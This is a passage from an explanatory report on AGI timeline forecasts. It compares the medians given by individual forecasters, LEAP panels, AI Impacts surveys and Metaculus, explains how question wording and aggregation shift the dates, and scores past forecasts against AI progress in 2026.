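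Patel noted that the two men did not see a huge difference between their probabilities, although 2040 and 2027 look far apart. If an intelligence explosion would soon lead to full automation, Erdil's numbers imply roughly a 10% chance per year until the end of 2028, then about 4% per year until 2040. Erdil also thinks the next two years are unusually likely to be decisive, but his median is late because he expects a long period of slower progress if an explosion doesn't happen soon.

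Mowshowitz took a position between them in November. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He said he would be surprised, but not shocked, if companies went ahead at full speed and still had nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

Erdil also expects, by the end of 2027, AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam, the largest online games store, and AI that can control robots to do simple chores such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. If an AI beat a new game after a few hours of play, as a person might, that would be good evidence that continual learning, the ability Patel thought was missing in 2025, had begun to arrive. Beating every game after practicing each one for the equivalent of centuries would be little evidence of it.

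## Expert panels, surveys and forecasting platforms

Erdil's 2040 and Kokotajlo's 2027 are the views of two people who have argued about AI for years. Panels and surveys put similar questions to hundreds or thousands of people, and their dates are mostly later. Three groups publish the most quoted dates. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer new questions about AI every month. AI Impacts, a research project, surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. Metaculus is a website where anyone can make a forecast.

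| Group | Asked | Milestone | Median date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LEAP experts | April to May 2026 | AGI for non-physical work, with a cost limit | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April to May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | October 2023 | Machines can do every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | October 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 2116 |
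| Metaculus users | October 2026 | General AI, including a robotics test | November 2030 |
| Metaculus users | October 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | September 2027 |

These medians are up to 89 years apart. Some of that gap comes from disagreement about AI, but a surprising amount comes from the wording of the questions.

### Who answers

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone it could find who had published at six leading venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 2,778 people (15%) replied. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI would not be especially likely to reply. People who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia still replied less often than average, and they expected human-level AI earlier, so a representative sample would probably have given slightly earlier dates.

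Few of these researchers make forecasts regularly. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, sees "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

LEAP selects its panel, which started with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy research, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Metaculus is open to anyone, and about 1,900 people have forecast on its main AGI question. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five kinds of forecaster and found none of them especially reliable, though every group had moved its dates earlier. AI researchers know the technology but have little practice at forecasting, while superforecasters have that practice but know less about the technology.

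### Tasks or occupations

AI Impacts asks some survey respondents, chosen at random, when unaided machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asks others the same about every *occupation*. For the 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reported a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

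Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet it was 69 years later. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because respondents to both versions were asked when automation would be feasible, regardless of whether anyone would use it. Those who got the occupations version may have given later dates because they considered particular jobs first, such as surgeon or AI researcher, and so had specific difficulties in mind.

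| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, which were little more than a year apart. The task date moved 13 years earlier and the occupation date 48 years earlier, both large revisions for such a short period. But changing the question's wording within a single survey shifted the date by more than either revision.

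How people state their uncertainty has a smaller effect on the dates. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes two formats. Some respondents give the number of years until the chance of a milestone reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, while others give the chance that it will arrive within fixed periods, such as 10 or 20 years. The two formats should produce the same probability curve, but answers about fixed periods tend to imply later dates.

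### Turning thousands of answers into one year

AI Impacts fits a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers and then averages the curves. LEAP usually reports the median panelist's answer. These methods can give very different dates when people disagree a lot.

Suppose two of five researchers see a 90% chance of the milestone by 2040 and 95% by 2060. The other three see a 10% chance by 2040, 25% by 2060 and 50% by 2100. The median researcher's 50% date is 2100. Averaging the five forecasts gives 42% by 2040 and 53% by 2060, so the average passes 50% in the mid-2050s. A newspaper could accurately report either 2100 or the mid-2050s as the date the researchers expect.

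In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski argued against quoting a single median year where this can be avoided. He combined the answers about tasks and occupations and found a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range is a better summary than the separate medians of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, but it spans 55 years, so it is little help in planning for the 2030s.

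Disagreement between experts is a large part of the spread within LEAP too. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attributed about half of the total variation in forecasts to this disagreement and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

### What LEAP's 2050 means

LEAP asked about AGI in its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Under the full definition in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the system must meet the limits on skill and cost, be commercially available, and reach the standard in *every* mainly non-physical occupation. The date therefore depends on the last occupation in which AI reaches the standard. An AI that had replaced programmers, accountants and translators but was still a mediocre tax lawyer would not qualify.

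The institute asked for two numbers: the chance that AGI will arrive before 2100 and, if it does, the year. The median expert gave an 80% chance. The often-quoted 2050 is the median answer to the second question, so it leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying the two answers gives a rough overall forecast:

| By | Chance, if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
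| --- | --- | --- |
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance of AGI reaches 50% around 2057 or 2058, though this is approximate because the median panelist on one question may not be the median panelist on the other. Still, the panel is somewhat more skeptical than its headline date suggests, although it gives a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039.

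These are forecasts of when more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists, which could be well after the technology arrives. Brockman and Legg disagreed about the same model, GPT-6 Astra, in September, and a panel of several hundred people could take years to reach a majority. A forecaster who expects qualifying AI in 2040, followed by a long argument about it, should give a date later than 2040.

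Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI this century, but their median year was 2047, three years before the experts'. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters had been more skeptical than experts, giving a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed, compared with the experts' 45.5%. LEAP defines AGI differently, but a median of 2047 with an 80% chance this century implies at least a 40% chance by 2050, about twice the superforecasters' earlier figure.

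LEAP members have also raised their estimates of AI's likely impact by 2040, which they rated in summer 2025 and again in wave 8 on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose by 0.20 for experts, to 8.06, and by 0.39 for superforecasters, to 7.89. Still, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer. The panel answered before AI's best mathematical results and METR's study of Anthropic, both of which led individual forecasters to change their dates.

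### Eight-hour tasks

In the same wave, panelists forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and gave even odds of it reaching eight hours by 2030. The corresponding forecasts were 3.5 hours and 2028 for superforecasters, and 3 hours and 2037 for the public.

The experts' two answers, 3.4 hours by the end of December 2026 and eight hours in 2030, are hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months, which is METR's original trend. Reaching eight hours takes another 1.2 doublings, which at the same pace would happen around September 2027. For AI to reach eight hours in 2030 instead, the doubling time would have to jump from seven months to between two and a half and three years at the start of 2027.

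Some panelists may have expected such a slowdown, and others may have worried that METR would run out of tasks long enough to measure the horizon. But many probably picked a year that felt cautious enough without working out the pace it implied.

On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR estimated Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes, close to what both experts and superforecasters expected for the end of December. Astra's 50% horizon is about a working week. If its 80% horizon is four to six times shorter, as METR found for earlier models, it is between 7 and 10 hours. AI may therefore have reached the experts' 2030 milestone in September 2026.

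### Three scenarios for 2030

In LEAP's early waves, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, and AI to use 7% of the country's electricity. Panelists also read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress up to 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The institute originally reported that experts gave this scenario a 23% chance.

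That was a mistake, because the question asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. A panelist who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate" would answer 23%, even though she sees no chance that half the panel will choose "rapid". A panelist who sees a 46% chance that half the panel will choose "rapid", and otherwise expects nobody to, would also answer 23%. The figure is therefore compatible with any probability from 0% to 46% that at least half the panel will choose "rapid". The institute corrected its report after a reader's critique, and titotal, the critic of the *AI 2027* model, later published a full explanation of the error, according to the discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

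The slow scenario was also fairly ambitious, and panelists had no option for less progress. A panelist who expected AI to stall had to predict votes for a scenario in which it kept advancing.

For a later wave, the institute instead made its questions conditional on the level of AI progress by 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to fall from about 2.5 million in 2023 to 1.65 million in 2050 if AI progress is slow and to 500,000 if it is rapid. Readers can use these forecasts without accepting the panel's dates.

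In another LEAP wave this summer, reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. LEAP's definition of AGI requires commercial availability, so a ban on release would delay the milestone even if the system already existed. The AI Futures Project's dates assume no substantial slowdown, but LEAP's do not.

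### Metaculus's two kinds of general AI

On Metaculus, a single system has to pass four tests to count as the first general AI. It must:

- survive a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it
- assemble a complicated model car
- average 90% on a large set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject
- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

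In late October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was 8 November 2030, with an interquartile range of March 2028 to October 2036.

Current models do very well on exam and programming questions, so the Metaculus date probably depends mostly on the tests involving the robot and the judges. LEAP requires no physical skill, but it does require excellence in every office job, while a company could build a system specifically to pass Metaculus's four tests. These different definitions could explain a good part of the 20 years between the two medians.

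The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* describes the weaker milestone as a system that can do what a typical college graduate finds easy. Its tests include solving the maths section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from pictures, and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The median forecast is now 3 September 2027, but a quarter of the probability falls before 23 September 2026, a date already past when Metaculus showed this forecast. Some users presumably think a system has already qualified without confirmation, and others may not have updated their forecasts.

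Earlier forecasts show how much the crowd's dates can move. Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI, saved copies of the general AI question from February and March 2026.

| Forecast made | Weakly general AI | General AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| About a year before The Decoder's article | October 2042 | |
| The Decoder's article | January 2026 | |
| 26 February 2026 | | April 2033 |
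| 15 March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| Late October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

Within about a year, the median forecast date for weakly general AI moved up by almost 17 years, to January 2026. That month has passed and the question is still open. Some system might pass if anyone ran all the tests, but forecasters still seem to have overreacted.

The Metaculus date for general AI has moved both later and earlier. 80,000 Hours reported in early 2025 that, over four years, the average expected wait had fallen from 50 years to five, which put general AI at about 2030. By February 2026 the median was in 2033. Greenblatt's forecast also moved later during that period, after GPT-5. The Metaculus median then moved seven months earlier in 17 days, soon after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, and another 22 months earlier by late October, after Mythos Preview and Astra. Three readings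 in a year are too few to separate the effect of each model, but individual forecasters who followed METR's results changed their dates in the same direction.

Metaculus forecasts on separate questions aren't especially consistent with each other. The median forecast from 357 users is a gap of 28 months between weakly general AI and superintelligence. If weakly general AI arrives in September 2027, that gap would put superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Medians of lopsided forecasts don't add up exactly, and fewer people answered the question about the gap, so the mismatch may not reflect any one person's beliefs.

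### How the groups have scored

Todd compared several groups' near-term forecasts with events in October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. Experts did better but also underestimated it.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Most LEAP panelists below Todd's 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
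| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 to 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most expected 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Effects on GDP and employment so far | Most expected no large effects | No large effects |

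The researchers' median date of 2054 for AI solving a Millennium Prize problem comes from a survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presented the results in September 2026, the same month that AI solved such a problem. LEAP's experts had looked more optimistic. Murphy and colleagues reported that these experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. If the probabilities are spread evenly over the years, the experts' forecast implies only about a 4% chance by September 2026 and the researchers' forecast about 3%, so the result counts against both groups almost equally.

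The comparison between superforecasters and experts also fits an older result from the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 and experts gave it 8.6%. AI won gold in 2025. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions, where assuming that things will stay roughly as they are often works, but that assumption works badly for a quantity that doubles every few months.

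AI company leaders were the only group that Todd judged mostly too optimistic, though only slightly. He suggests that what they expected to take six months usually took six to 18 months. If the same ratio held over longer periods, Anthropic's March 2025 forecast of powerful AI in about two years would come true between March 2027 and March 2031. That assumption is doubtful, because seeing unreleased models helps much less with forecasts that far ahead.

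### What a missed benchmark means for 2050

Measured in time, these errors range from months to decades. Revenue reached the superforecasters' figure about five months early, and the time horizon was close to its year-end forecast with more than seven months left. The mathematical milestone came 28 years before the researchers' median. If people have misjudged the rate of progress, their errors tend to grow with the length of the forecast, so a date in 2050 may be far off.

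But scoring these forecasts in 2026 makes them look worse than they may turn out to be, because the only long-range forecasts already known to be wrong are those where AI arrived ahead of schedule. Nobody can show that a forecast for 2040 was too early until that year has passed. Questions with a fixed end date, such as AI use at work at the end of 2025, don't have this bias, and the panel's error on that question was modest.

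The wider record is more mixed. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey and concluded that researchers had got the overall pace of progress up to 2023 about right. An earlier Open Philanthropy study of Metaculus's AI forecasts found that users had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other measures, such as the growth in computing power, which AGI also depends on.

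To meet LEAP's AGI milestone, AI has to do messy work in every office occupation at an acceptable price, and the panel has to agree that it can. The panelists correctly forecast small economic effects, which suggests that they understood how slowly better test scores lead to changes in ordinary work. They deserve only limited credit for this, though, because nearly everyone made the same forecast, including Todd, who thought AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility.

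The benchmark errors are still evidence against the late dates, because AGI requires the skills that benchmarks measure as well as those they miss. Suppose a panelist reaches 2050 by allowing eight years from 2026 for AI to master work with checkable answers and another 16 for everything else. If the first part takes only four years, her date moves to 2046. If faster AI research also shortens the second part by at least half, as Patel and Kokotajlo expect, her date moves to 2038 or earlier.

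Forecasters who expected AGI soon have done better on some near-term questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a separate survey in which half the participants expected human-level AI by 2030. Their median forecasts for 2025 were close on most benchmarks, including FrontierMath, but too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. This is some evidence for their view of how fast AI improves, though people who always expect rapid progress will also score well in a year when progress is rapid. One good year of benchmark forecasts is much weaker evidence that they are right about 2030.
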